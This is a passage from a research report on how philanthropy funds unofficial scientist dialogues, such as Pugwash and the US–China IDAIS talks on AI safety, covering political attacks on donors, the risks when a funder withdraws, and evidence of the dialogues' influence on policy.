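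The attacks became official in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about the pace of AI development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian", and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission.

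The movement was an easy political target, and Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of its members leaned left. But the donors' views on AI were more popular than the label, since 63 per cent of Americans in a recent poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

Other writers followed the money that autumn, and they disagreed about whom it served:

| Critic | Date in 2026 | Charge |
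|---|---|---|
| Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* | 17 September | Anthropic's allies fund supposedly independent warnings about AI |
| Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* | 12 October | The movement gives Silicon Valley's rich an excuse for oligarchy |
| Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* | 29 October | Donors, advocacy groups and political committees planned a campaign for a government slowdown |
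| Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* | 19 November | The movement is too close to AI companies to oppose them |

Crozier wrote for the conservative *Washington Examiner* and Gyauch-Lewis for the left-wing *New Republic*. The Cox Committee had noticed a similar reversal. An earlier congressional inquiry, in 1915, mostly heard fears that foundations would serve wealth and privilege, but by 1952 the common fear was that they were enemies of capitalism. The committee thought neither fear was justified. Both charges contain some truth for AI safety donors, because Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic and also pay for work that could lead to limits on its products.

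The donors' financial interests will probably keep the dispute going. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next wave of safety funding depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Redwood Research, which had investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's systems, was funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A critic can now say that the money for investigating an AI company comes from that company's own success.

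Election spending has made it harder to call the cause nonpartisan. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described the trend in October. Opponents of regulation had started earlier with Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By mid-October, the committee had reported no new donations for a quarter and safety committees had become a major source of campaign money, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Even if IDAIS's donors gave none of that money, many readers will not distinguish them from the AI safety donors who did.

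### Have critics gone after the US–China dialogues?

No one is known to have published an attack on IDAIS, or on any other American–Chinese AI dialogue, over its donors. But a hostile journalist could easily write one about IDAIS. Sacks has named Moskovitz, whose money supports IDAIS, as a backer of the supposed plot, the scientists have presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, and the administration thinks a slowdown would help China.

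The dialogues may have escaped criticism because they are small. The known grants to IDAIS come to about $2.7 million, less than 0.3 per cent of the billion dollars that Weiss-Blatt counted. IDAIS also has no staff in Congress and cannot help candidates win elections. Critics have concentrated on fellowships, think tanks, press campaigns and elections, which affect American law more directly.

Talking to China about AI may become a partisan issue no matter who funds the talks. On 18 September 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) announced an appeal for official talks, and the legislators in its title were all Democrats. If only one party supports such talks, a private dialogue will look partisan too.

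### The view from China

Chinese officials have worried more about the American state than about American parties. China's law on foreign charities applies to foundations from every country, but American ones have attracted particular suspicion. In December 2019 the foreign ministry announced sanctions on several American organisations, which its spokeswoman accused of encouraging violence and separatism in Hong Kong. The sanctions covered both the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, and Human Rights Watch, which relies on private donors and refuses government money.

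The ministry evidently did not think private funding made an organisation independent. Inderjeet Parmar reached a similar view of Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie, though by very different reasoning, and the 1967 exposure of the CIA's funding conduits gives the suspicion some historical basis. But the sanctions were also a reprisal for an American law on Hong Kong, so their timing reflects relations between the governments as much as it reflects anything about the organisations.

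Scientific work has faced fewer obstacles, since the charity law encourages foreign funding for it. No Chinese official is known to have objected to IDAIS's American donors, perhaps because officials trust the Chinese partners who handle the local arrangements. If so, a change in the partners' standing could matter more than anything the donors do.

### What best predicts trouble

The dialogues differed enough in their funding to allow a rough test.

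| Dialogue | Donor's public politics | Reliance on one donor | Relations between the countries | Known attack through the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash under Eaton, 1957–60 | Constant | High | Uneven, then very bad in 1960 | Yes, severe |
| SADS, 1963–75 | Not prominent | High | Mostly improving | None |
| National Academy committee, 1981–85 | Not prominent | Low | Bad | None |
| NRDC's seismic stations, 1986–87 | Mixed | Low | Improving | None, though a Pentagon official criticised the project |
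| IDAIS, 2023–26 | Prominent on AI risk | Two donors gave 83 per cent | Tense | None, though critics attacked two of its donors |

A donor's public statements about the dialogue itself are the best predictor of trouble. Tallinn and Moskovitz are well known for their views on AI, and critics have attacked them without mentioning IDAIS. Eaton, by contrast, spoke about the Pugwash conferences, used their name and released what the scientists wanted to keep private, so newspapers could treat his opinions as those of the scientists. A donor with strong politics seems to be a manageable risk as long as he doesn't speak for the dialogue.

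Reliance on one donor is by itself a poor predictor of whether a dialogue will look partisan. Ford paid for SADS for about twelve years without any known scandal. But having only one donor does make an accusation of partisanship harder to answer, because the organisers cannot point to other supporters. In 1960, the American scientists had to write to the newspapers partly because Eaton had paid for so much.

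Hiding a dialogue's funding is riskier than keeping its discussions private. SADS and the National Academy committee kept their discussions private for years with no apparent harm, and Congress and the State Department knew about such meetings. Hidden funding can also go years without causing trouble, but when it comes out, the concealment itself causes a scandal. The student leaders who took CIA money suffered more from the secrecy than they would have from an open government grant. In 2023, the complaint that Open Philanthropy's influence was "all kind of hidden" was easier for readers to grasp than the argument about long-term risk.

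Bad relations between the two countries make every existing problem worse but do not seem to create new ones. The National Academy committee met its Soviet counterparts through some of the worst years of the late Cold War. In 1960 the U-2 affair and the failed summit turned remarks Eaton had been making for years into a crisis, but even then it was an American election that forced the scientists to act.

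In most of these cases, domestic politics is a better guide than diplomacy to when a donor makes a dialogue look partisan. The nuclear freeze became a party cause in a presidential election year, and much of the criticism of AI safety donors came in the two months before the 2026 midterms. The Senate staff's 1961 attack on Pugwash showed that the donor was not always the real objection.

These are only five dialogues, and a quiet meeting may have had critics who never wrote anything down. Still, the pattern suggests that IDAIS's organisers should worry most about timing. If they published a call for limits that the White House had already rejected, during a campaign that other AI safety donors were paying to influence, critics would have a reason to look up who funds the meetings, and could find out quickly because the grants are public.

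## What happens to a dialogue when its funder leaves?

Donors to scientist dialogues have usually left because their interests changed, and rarely because a dialogue embarrassed them. After the Cold War the Ford Foundation gradually turned towards education and social justice in the United States, though later in the 1990s Pasic still profiled it among foundations working on security. By then the Pew Charitable Trusts, which had paid for a global security programme at Cambridge University, had moved to American public affairs, and the Joyce Mertz-Gilmore Foundation had narrowed its peace programme to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

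Pasic cites Mary Lord, an analyst of international grants, who found that foundations' giving for peace and security fell after the Cold War while their total giving rose. Pasic was not sure how much the fall meant, since some foundations had begun to treat environmental damage and human rights as security problems too. This broader view of security did little to help physicists who wanted to keep meeting Russian physicists to discuss missiles.

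### The Cornell endowment

In 1978, Ford's first grant to Cornell's Peace Studies Program, $400,000 over five years, was running out. Ford offered $500,000 towards an endowment if the university added $250,000, so that research and teaching on arms control could continue indefinitely.

Ford also wanted Cornell to give the programme $30,000 in the first full year, on top of the endowment's income, and more in later years. In its letter, Ford tied the increases to both inflation and the growth of the university's budget, but did not specify which to use if the two differed. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted the terms and told Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, that the university would look for further endowment.

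At a payout of 4 per cent, the $750,000 fund would yield $30,000 a year, so the university's payment would have doubled the programme's income. Even then, the total would have been only three-quarters of what Ford had been giving each year. Cornell never made the payments. Its centre for international studies provided some office space and administrative help, but less over time. A yearly payment of $30,000 in 1978 would be worth nearly $150,000 in 2025 money, or more than $6 million over 45 years.

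Judith Reppy, who worked in the programme, discovered the commitment in the early 1980s. In October 1983 a Cornell vice-president, Robert Barker, warned in a memo that the university might be "delinquent" on its promise to raise more endowment. Later appeals to the administration failed.

Bundy had left Ford in 1979, a year after making the bargain. The staff who remembered it left too, and Ford lost interest in the subject. Ford could have asked for its money back, but it had no further payment to withhold. The people who had lost out worked for Cornell, so they could complain only to their own employer.

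Cornell did keep a later agreement, using the MacArthur Foundation's 2002 funding for science and security posts to create a new post. A salaried post may be easier to protect than an annual transfer, because its holder will notice if the money stops.

The endowment was only a partial failure. The weekly seminar that Ford's first grant supported still meets. Harvard's centre had more than 400 research fellows in its first 25 years. But even Harvard, which had received far more from Ford, needed another donor. The Belfer family re-endowed the centre in 1997, and it was renamed after them.

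### MacArthur's exit

MacArthur reviewed its nuclear programme in late 2020, concluded that it was not on course to meet its goals, and decided to end it earlier than planned. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, the foundation announced in early 2021 that funding would stop in 2023. In between, it made a last round of grants, which it called a capstone, meant to leave the field in better shape.

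The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* reports that the capstone consisted of 42 grants totalling more than $30 million. The largest share, $12.8 million, went to ten "anchor" organisations, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and Harvard's Managing the Atom project, as flexible support while they looked for other donors. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* lists "helping sustain diplomatic dialogues" as part of the same effort. MacArthur made the last of these grants in 2022, and the work they funded ended in 2024.

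Estimates of how much the field lost vary. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimates that MacArthur gave about $15 million of the field's $47 million a year, or 32 per cent. A grantee said MacArthur put its own share at about 45 per cent, but only of funding for civil society groups. Another estimate puts the fall in total giving at 40 per cent, from $50 million a year to $30 million.

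Toma expected the net loss to be smaller, about $5 million a year from 2024, because the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million a year. Even so, she predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She was writing to persuade new donors to step in, which may explain some of the urgency. But she also noted that some organisations had few large funders apart from MacArthur, a real danger that the average doesn't show.

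The effects were milder than she feared, at least at first. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews with grantees, funders and nuclear experts, held between December 2022 and July 2024. Nearly half of the ten anchor organisations had found some replacement money, though the summary does not give the amounts. Most were anxious but hopeful. A couple thought that they or the whole field were in crisis, and a couple were confident. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of poor working conditions as well as a lack of money.

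The evaluators rated this part of the capstone as "good progress", which seems generous when more than half of the organisations had replaced none of the funding. The evaluators finished their interviews in the year the grants ended, too early to see what would happen without the money, and their summary doesn't name any dialogue that closed.

Toma adds that an organisation's survival is not always good. Some funders keep a favourite grantee on "philanthropic life-support", giving it enough to stay open but too little to do its work well. She had closed an organisation herself, and thought MacArthur's departure might be the right moment for others to merge or shut down. But a dialogue is probably harder to merge than a research group, because its main asset is its relationships with people in another country.

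### Who kept Pugwash going?

MacArthur stopped giving to Pugwash long before leaving the nuclear field. MacArthur Foundation's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* lists nine grants between 1991 and 2005, totaling $2,875,000. Two of them, for $350,000 each, paid for the international secretariat from 1996 to about 2000. The last of the nine ran until 2008 or 2009. MacArthur Foundation's *U.S. Pugwash* lists the only later grant to any part of Pugwash, $45,000 in 2025 to help young people attend a conference in Japan.

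By then Pugwash had another regular donor, the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The dates and terms below come from two pages of Carnegie's grant records, *US Pugwash* and *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, but neither page gives amounts. Carnegie's *Annual Report 2010* (2010) and *Annual Report 2012* (2012) give two of the amounts, and its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) gives the latest. The $750,000 comes from an undated list of 48 grants that Carnegie approved, and almost certainly belongs to December 2019.

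| Date | Purpose | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | Dialogue on South Asian security | Not given | 43 months |
| December 2007 | Dialogue on the Greater Middle East | Not given | 24 months |
| December 2009 | Dialogue on the Greater Middle East | $320,000 | 24 months |
| December 2011 | Dialogue on the Greater Middle East | $500,000 | 24 months |
| December 2013 | Research, dialogue and outreach on the Greater Middle East | Not given | 29 months |
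| December 2015 | General support | Not given | 24 months |
| December 2017 | Core support | Not given | 24 months |
| December 2019 | General support | $750,000 | 24 months, later 53 |
| September 2023 | Dialogues on reducing nuclear risks | Not given | 16 months |
| December 2025 | General support | $500,000 | 24 months |

Carnegie has supported Pugwash almost continuously for more than twenty years. The one clear gap was from January to December 2025, after the 2023 grant ran out. But most grants lasted two years, and Pugwash had to win each renewal.

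Carnegie gave Pugwash more time to spend the 2019 grant, probably because the pandemic had stopped most travel. The extension kept the money from lapsing but did not add to it, so the $750,000 was spread over 53 months, or about $170,000 a year instead of $375,000.

Pugwash survived the change of funder, but the new money was for different work. MacArthur had mostly paid for general conferences, the secretariat and arms control work. Carnegie's grants between 2004 and 2013 were for talks about particular regions, including workshops that brought Iranians together with Americans and Europeans. Pugwash had been holding meetings in Tehran since 2003, so Carnegie may have been backing work the scientists had chosen. But for some years neither foundation gave Pugwash much unrestricted money.

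Pugwash has other donors. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *La Fondation Pugwash pour la Science et les Relations Internationales* lists a recent general-support grant of $175,000 over eighteen months to Pugwash's foundation in Geneva.

Carnegie now describes itself as the largest private funder of nuclear security. In January 2026 it also gave the National Academy of Sciences $350,000 for unofficial talks between Americans and Russians. If Carnegie left, two of the oldest lines of contact between the countries' scientists would lose a donor. A new group of funders might fill part of the gap. Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and the Global Challenges Foundation joined Carnegie in a consortium that chose eight of the twenty grants announced that month, worth about $3 million. One provided $400,000 to strengthen crisis channels between nuclear rivals, including the United States and China.

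The Kettering Foundation, which ran the Dartmouth Conference itself, kept the meetings going after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993, Harold Saunders and his Russian colleagues began a long dialogue among the sides in Tajikistan's civil war. It is unclear whether Kettering still pays for the conference. An operating foundation's support is harder to trace than Carnegie's because money it spends on its own programme need not appear in any list of grants, and it could end that support by not calling another meeting.

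### Is public money steadier?

American public money has recently been less steady than MacArthur's. The United States Institute of Peace was founded in 1984 as an independent non-profit. In March 2025, while Congress was still funding it, the Trump administration removed most of its board and took over its headquarters. At the end of the month, the administration dismissed most of the staff by email.

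The Pentagon's Minerva programme, which had funded social science at universities since 2008, ended the same year. Its 2024 budget was as much as $46.8 million, about the amount Toma thought all private donors together were giving for nuclear security. Minerva's researchers had already learned that official support could stop for reasons unconnected with their work. After WikiLeaks published secret military documents in 2010, one political scientist went nearly a year without authorisation to use data on airstrikes.

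Neither the institute nor Minerva was a major funder of scientist dialogues, so these cuts are only indirect evidence. Still, MacArthur's grantees had about three years to prepare, while most of the institute's staff had no notice.

European governments have a better record. Peace research institutes in Oslo and Stockholm, which date from around the 1960s, kept going after the Cold War while American foundations were losing interest. They also took private money, such as the $250,000 that Carnegie gave the Stockholm institute in 2010 for a project on arms reductions that included working groups of Russian and European experts. Public money seems to be steady where the main political parties agree that the work is worth doing, which was no longer the case in Washington by 2025.

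### How exposed is IDAIS?

No main donor is known to have left IDAIS yet, so the published grants are the best guide to how losing one would affect it. These grants total $2,117,513, excluding $580,000 that Jaan Tallinn's fund recommended but may not have paid. Open Philanthropy gave about 55 per cent of the total, Tallinn 24 per cent and the Packard Foundation 21 per cent.

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding the results. The same sum works for donors. One donor who gives everything scores 1, and three equal donors score 0.33. For IDAIS the sum is:

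0.55² + 0.24² + 0.21² ≈ 0.40

It would have the same score with two and a half equal donors. If Tallinn did pay the $580,000, the score falls slightly, to 0.38. The six known gifts in the American Pugwash group's 1962 accounts score 0.20, though they made up less than half of the group's money.

These figures are rough because the grants cover different years and the list may be incomplete. A single year can look much worse than the total. The only published grant dated 2026 is Packard's $150,000, which alone would give a score of 1, though Open Philanthropy's undated grants may have covered part of that year too.

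Losing Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, would do the most damage. Confirmed gifts from Tallinn and Packard total $950,000, which is less than $240,000 a year if they cover 2023 to 2026. That could pay for a meeting or a couple of staff, but probably not for the organisation as it is now.

A replacement funder would be easier to find in AI safety than in the nuclear field, since Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 alone came to more than eight times Toma's figure for all private nuclear funding. But many AI safety donors made their money in technology, and a crash in that industry could hurt several of them at once. Longview gives to both AI safety and nuclear security, so some nuclear groups may now share this risk.

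### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The AI safety field has already lost a large donor suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues funded the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and AI safety was one of its main causes.

On 10 November 2022 the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some charities lost money they had been counting on to pay salaries. Others risked having to return money they had already received, because the lawyers handling the bankruptcy could try to recover it for FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, a group of charities linked to effective altruism, eventually agreed to repay about $27 million.

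Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reduced the harm by inviting applications from groups that had lost their funding. This was possible only because Open Philanthropy was a larger donor whose fortune had survived. It became the biggest known supporter of IDAIS, which began a year later. If Coefficient Giving ran into trouble, there would be no other AI safety donor of its size to help.

### Endowments, longer grants, reserves and more donors

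An endowment gives the most protection but costs far more than IDAIS has ever raised. To replace IDAIS's estimated income of $675,000 to $900,000 a year, an endowment paying out 4 per cent annually would need $17 million to $22.5 million, which is six to eight times everything its known donors have given or promised. A smaller fund, the size of Pugwash's $5 million goal, might still pay one or two people to keep in touch with the participants during a bad year.

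Cornell's experience suggests that the donor should fund the whole endowment at the start rather than rely on the host to add to it each year. If the host must contribute, someone outside the host institution needs the right to see the accounts and demand payment.

Longer grants are more realistic. A three-year grant would spare the Safe AI Forum two of the renewals it faces with Packard's twelve-month grants. The payment schedule also matters. A promise to pay in yearly instalments protects the recipient if the donor loses interest, but not if the donor goes bankrupt. MacArthur paid its 1984 grant to the National Academy in full at the start, which protected the Academy against both.

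A reserve equal to a year's spending would give the organisers time to look for another funder. They could build one only from general or core support. If a donor collapses, as FTX did, they may have to return any savings that came from its money.

Adding donors would lower the concentration score the most. Two new ones giving $500,000 each would bring it down from 0.40 to 0.24. They would help more if their money came from outside the technology industry. Carnegie is a plausible candidate, since its fortune came from steel and its founder is long dead. It already funds work on AI and nuclear weapons, and in January 2026 it made a $400,000 grant for a training programme on the two subjects. Finding new donors takes time, as Bernard Feld learned when he looked for some for the American Pugwash group.

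The cheapest measure is to agree in advance how a donor will leave. MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation starting a programme should make a concrete, clear plan for ending it. Carnegie marks some payments as final grants, so the recipient knows not to expect another. In 2012 it gave a final grant of $200,000 to the Connect U.S. Fund, a group of donors that expected to close within about a year. IDAIS could ask each donor for a year's notice and a final grant, which would cost the donor nothing until it decided to leave.

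If the money ran out, the participants might still revive the talks later, as Paul Doty and his colleagues did after SADS ended. Most of the scientists in IDAIS would keep their jobs if the Safe AI Forum closed, and many would still see each other at conferences, but they would lose the people who arrange their meetings.

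## How much of the dialogues' results can be credited to the money?

A donor who funds a scientist dialogue to reduce the risk of war or disaster relies on a chain of events. The grant has to produce a meeting that would not otherwise have happened. The meeting has to change what the participants think, and governments have to listen to them and act differently because of it. The new policy then has to reduce the danger. There is good evidence for the start of this chain, but much less for the end, which donors care about most.

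### Open Philanthropy's reading of Pugwash

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) considered the case of Pugwash in 2019, four years before the first IDAIS meeting. It had paid for a literature review by the historian Paul Rubinson. Karnofsky thought the review made "a fairly strong case" that the conferences had moved governments towards cooperation and disarmament. People closely involved in the negotiations had credited Pugwash with helping to bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had also told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists were crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons.

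Karnofsky saw the American group's work as a potentially impressive example of what philanthropy could do, because the group had run on so little money in the 1960s. But he took the claims about Pugwash's impact "at face value" and had not reviewed a detailed case for them. He also doubted that donors could still find ways to achieve so much with so little money, because total giving had grown so much since the 1960s.

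IDAIS partly supports his doubt, since its estimated income exceeds the $500,000 a year he thought an influential series of conferences could easily raise. But easy fundraising makes it harder to credit any one grant with the results. If Jaan Tallinn or another donor would have given the money otherwise, Open Philanthropy's $1.17 million led to fewer extra meetings than it seems to have.

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have publicly linked its support for IDAIS to the Pugwash review. Coefficient Giving says its historical research "continues to inform our approach", but its page on that research doesn't mention IDAIS. In summarizing the review, Coefficient Giving is also more confident than Karnofsky was. It calls philanthropists the main backers of the Pugwash meetings, which it says "likely contributed significantly to greater international cooperation and, ultimately, disarmament".

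### Who paid for the conferences that mattered?

Private money clearly made the 1957 conference happen, but its role soon became harder to separate from that of governments. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reports that in the 1960s the host country's national science academy financed each conference. It names the Theodor Körner Foundation as the main funder of the two Austrian conferences in 1958 and 1959. The foundation was private, but its support suited the Austrian government, which wanted the country to become a hub for international nuclear affairs.

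The conferences that supposedly helped produce the two treaties therefore relied heavily on academies, some of which answered to Communist governments. Foundations helped pay the Americans' fares, which may still have mattered a great deal, because a disarmament conference without Americans would have had little point. But Coefficient Giving's description of philanthropists as the main backers fits the American group better than Pugwash as a whole.

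### The evidence for Pugwash's influence

Kraft and colleagues distinguish direct influence on policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Their evidence includes the Nobel Peace Prize, tributes from Henry Kissinger and Gorbachev, and greetings from heads of state, though McGeorge Bundy had thought such greetings banal. This evidence shows that politicians valued Pugwash, or at least saw some advantage in praising it.

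Better evidence is hard to find because many of the government papers are still classified and participants wrote much of the early history. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that Pugwash has no institutional archive, so historians depend on personal collections such as Rotblat's papers in Cambridge. Rotblat was honest but hardly neutral. In Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash*, he said the meetings' effects had sometimes taken a long time to appear, and added, "I don't think we should be too modest."

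Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) reviewed a collection of six national histories of Pugwash in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. The historian Lodovica Clavarino called Pugwash's impact on nuclear policy probably the hardest question to assess, and thought the collection's contributors had perhaps been wise not to address it fully.

The ABM Treaty is the best-documented case. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the foreign ministry, so his account does not rest on Western memories alone. At first, Soviet participants did not accept that defending a country against missiles could be dangerous. The Americans argued that neither side would dare to strike first if each could still destroy the other after being attacked, and that missile defences would upset this balance. The Soviet government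 eventually agreed to limit them.

Even the Soviet documents call for some caution. Evangelista particularly valued a 1972 report on fifteen years of Pugwash by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group. But Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had as much reason as any American grantee to make the results sound good. SADS was also holding talks in the years before the treaty, so a Ford officer could reasonably have claimed some of the credit, but nobody could say how much each group deserved.

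The case for crediting Pugwash with the test ban is weaker because other causes were so powerful. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them, causing alarm around the world three years before the first Pugwash conference. The historian John Krige, another of the reviewers, notes that even the State Department's short history of the treaty mentions public attention to fallout. Pugwash may have added to this pressure, since its scientists shared data on radiation and discussed its dangers. Krige suggests that historians should study whether this work affected the treaty.

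Officials had also been pursuing a wider ban for years. Burr and Montford (2003) write that pressure on both sides to continue testing ended an earlier moratorium and shaped the limited treaty. According to the Nuclear Museum, the State Department says the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons but set an important precedent. So even if a donor deserved some credit for the treaty, it would be credit for a fairly modest result.

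In Gorbachev's case, credit is hard to assign because the same Soviet scientists were talking to several American groups. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes contacts through Pugwash, the National Academy of Sciences and the Federation of American Scientists. Yevgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, took part in both Pugwash and the National Academy's talks, so if he changed his mind about something, it would be hard to say which meeting was the reason.

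The Americans did not know they were talking to a future leader's advisers. Frank von Hippel recalled in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2021) that "we hoped they were influential but we didn't know." He also credits the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, which he thinks showed Gorbachev that the military did not control all of American politics. Donors had supported that campaign too.

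### Persuading Moscow, and losing in Washington

Rubinson's own research is much less encouraging than Open Philanthropy's reading of his review. In his doctoral dissertation, *Containing science*, he describes "the consistent defeat of scientists' dissent" in the United States. The government questioned the loyalty of scientists who objected to nuclear weapons on moral grounds. When scientists made technical objections, officials promoted technical replies from scientists who favoured the weapons. He concludes that the Cold War ended on terms unrelated to scientists and nuclear weapons.

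In his later book, *Redefining Science*, Rubinson argues that the government withstood the scientists' efforts by treating science as strictly technical and dismissing moral objections as emotional. According to *Review of "Redefining Science"* (2017), many scientists adapted to the prevailing nuclear strategy, while those who wanted disarmament on moral grounds lost favour with policymakers, so the scientists who kept their access to government were often those who asked for the least change.

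The test ban fits this pattern, since scientists both raised and answered the doubts about monitoring underground tests. Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* describes how seismologists refuted the argument that a country could hide a test in a large underground cavity. But as long as the dispute remained technical, a government that wanted to keep testing could find another expert to support its position.

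Rubinson and Evangelista may both be right, because Rubinson's argument is about Washington and Evangelista's best evidence comes from Moscow. American scientists could have failed to change their own government's policy and still persuaded Soviet colleagues to accept limits on missile defence. If so, donors who paid for the Americans' travel had most of their effect on the Soviet side, which they were not funding.

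However, the theory the Americans taught was deterrence, which requires both sides to keep nuclear weapons. Japanese members of Pugwash objected to this in the 1960s. Some thought relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the manifesto Russell and Einstein had signed. A donor who wanted stable deterrence could count the ABM Treaty as a success, but one who wanted abolition might think the meetings had helped make the weapons respectable. Coefficient Giving's phrase "ultimately, disarmament" obscures this disagreement.

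Governments also used the meetings for their own ends. The historian Gordon Barrett argues that China sent scientists to Pugwash partly to hide its nuclear ambitions, and its participation ended in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test. Krige thinks Barrett is too hostile and notes that other delegations had national strategies too. His American example is Jerome Wiesner, who could be relied on to present ideas already circulating in Washington without being told to. Most donors were paying for meetings that would carry scientists' views to governments, but in these cases the meetings carried a government's views to the scientists.

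### MacArthur's $100 million "Big Bet"

Professional evaluators might be able to judge what a foundation's money achieved better than historians working from scattered papers. The MacArthur Foundation hired the consultancy ORS Impact to assess its last major nuclear strategy, which it called a Big Bet. Under that strategy, MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. That is about $18 million a year, more than forty times the inflation-adjusted amount the American Pugwash group wanted for 1963.

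MacArthur's money paid for policy research and training as well as dialogues. The foundation hoped that this work would make the system of nuclear treaties and norms more stable by 2025. It expected that by 2030 countries would negotiate an agreement to stop producing the uranium and plutonium used in weapons and to eliminate existing stocks.

The *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews, surveys, grant reports and a scorecard of legislation in Congress. It found good evidence that grantees had produced credible proposals, reached officials and kept talks open between governments that were barely cooperating. It found much weaker evidence that this work had affected the number of nuclear weapons or of countries that held them. Those numbers had not changed significantly, but the evaluators found it hard to connect even that to the private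 dialogues or policy research.

The evaluators called most of the gains from dialogue "palliative", meaning it had slowed a decline without reversing it. In the same period, the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the nuclear agreement with Iran. They could not tell whether to attribute the strategy's shortfall to the political climate, gaps in their own data or a fault in its logic.

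They had more success linking grantees' work to narrow national decisions, which they did in four cases in the United States, Japan and Finland, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina. None of the four was an agreement between rival powers, and in most of them a government was already considering a choice and could use technical advice.

The MacArthur Foundation presents the evaluation as showing that its grantees had "a significant impact" on nuclear risk, but accepts that the strategy had no clear path to its main goal. Both statements can be true, though "significant impact" sounds much more favorable than "palliative". The foundation also warns that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field would misuse the report.

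That warning is fair, because the evaluators were judging an ambitious plan against a deadline. Five years may also be too short, if Rotblat was right that a meeting's effects can take a long time to appear. But the evaluation weakens any claim that more money and better record-keeping would easily reveal a dialogue's influence. A dialogue that prevents something from getting worse is hard to distinguish from one that achieves nothing, because both leave little to measure.

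### Have AI dialogues changed an official text?

IDAIS can show that its grants produced meetings, joint statements and access to Chinese officials. It is harder to show that the meetings changed anyone's mind, since many of the scientists were already worried about advanced AI. Since 2024, there has been no documented case of an official text taking its wording or a proposal from a privately funded AI dialogue.

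The closest thing to such a claim is in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The report credits unofficial dialogues, including the first two IDAIS meetings, with statements that "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", but it does not name any negotiation or text. It supports the claim by citing a paper on promising topics for dialogues between the United States and China.

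The dates at least allow for some influence:

| Date | Who | Proposal or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Red lines for AI, enforced through national rules and international cooperation |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Emergency preparedness, a "Safety Assurance Framework" and research on verification |
| November 2024 | US and Chinese governments | Humans, not AI, will control the launch of nuclear weapons |
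| April 2026 | IDAIS, London | Joint work against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |
| May 2026 | US and Chinese governments | New talks on AI safety |
| September 2026 | US and Chinese governments | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |

The nuclear agreement came eight months after IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and is a kind of red line. But Brookings and Tsinghua had by then been discussing AI and national security for about five years, so their dialogue is at least as plausible a private source of the agreement. Military officials in both countries also had obvious reasons to want a human in charge of nuclear weapons.

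The closest match between a dialogue's request and a later government plan is a channel for AI-related incidents. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists in Venice asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies. Two years later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the United States would set up such a channel and hold talks in November.

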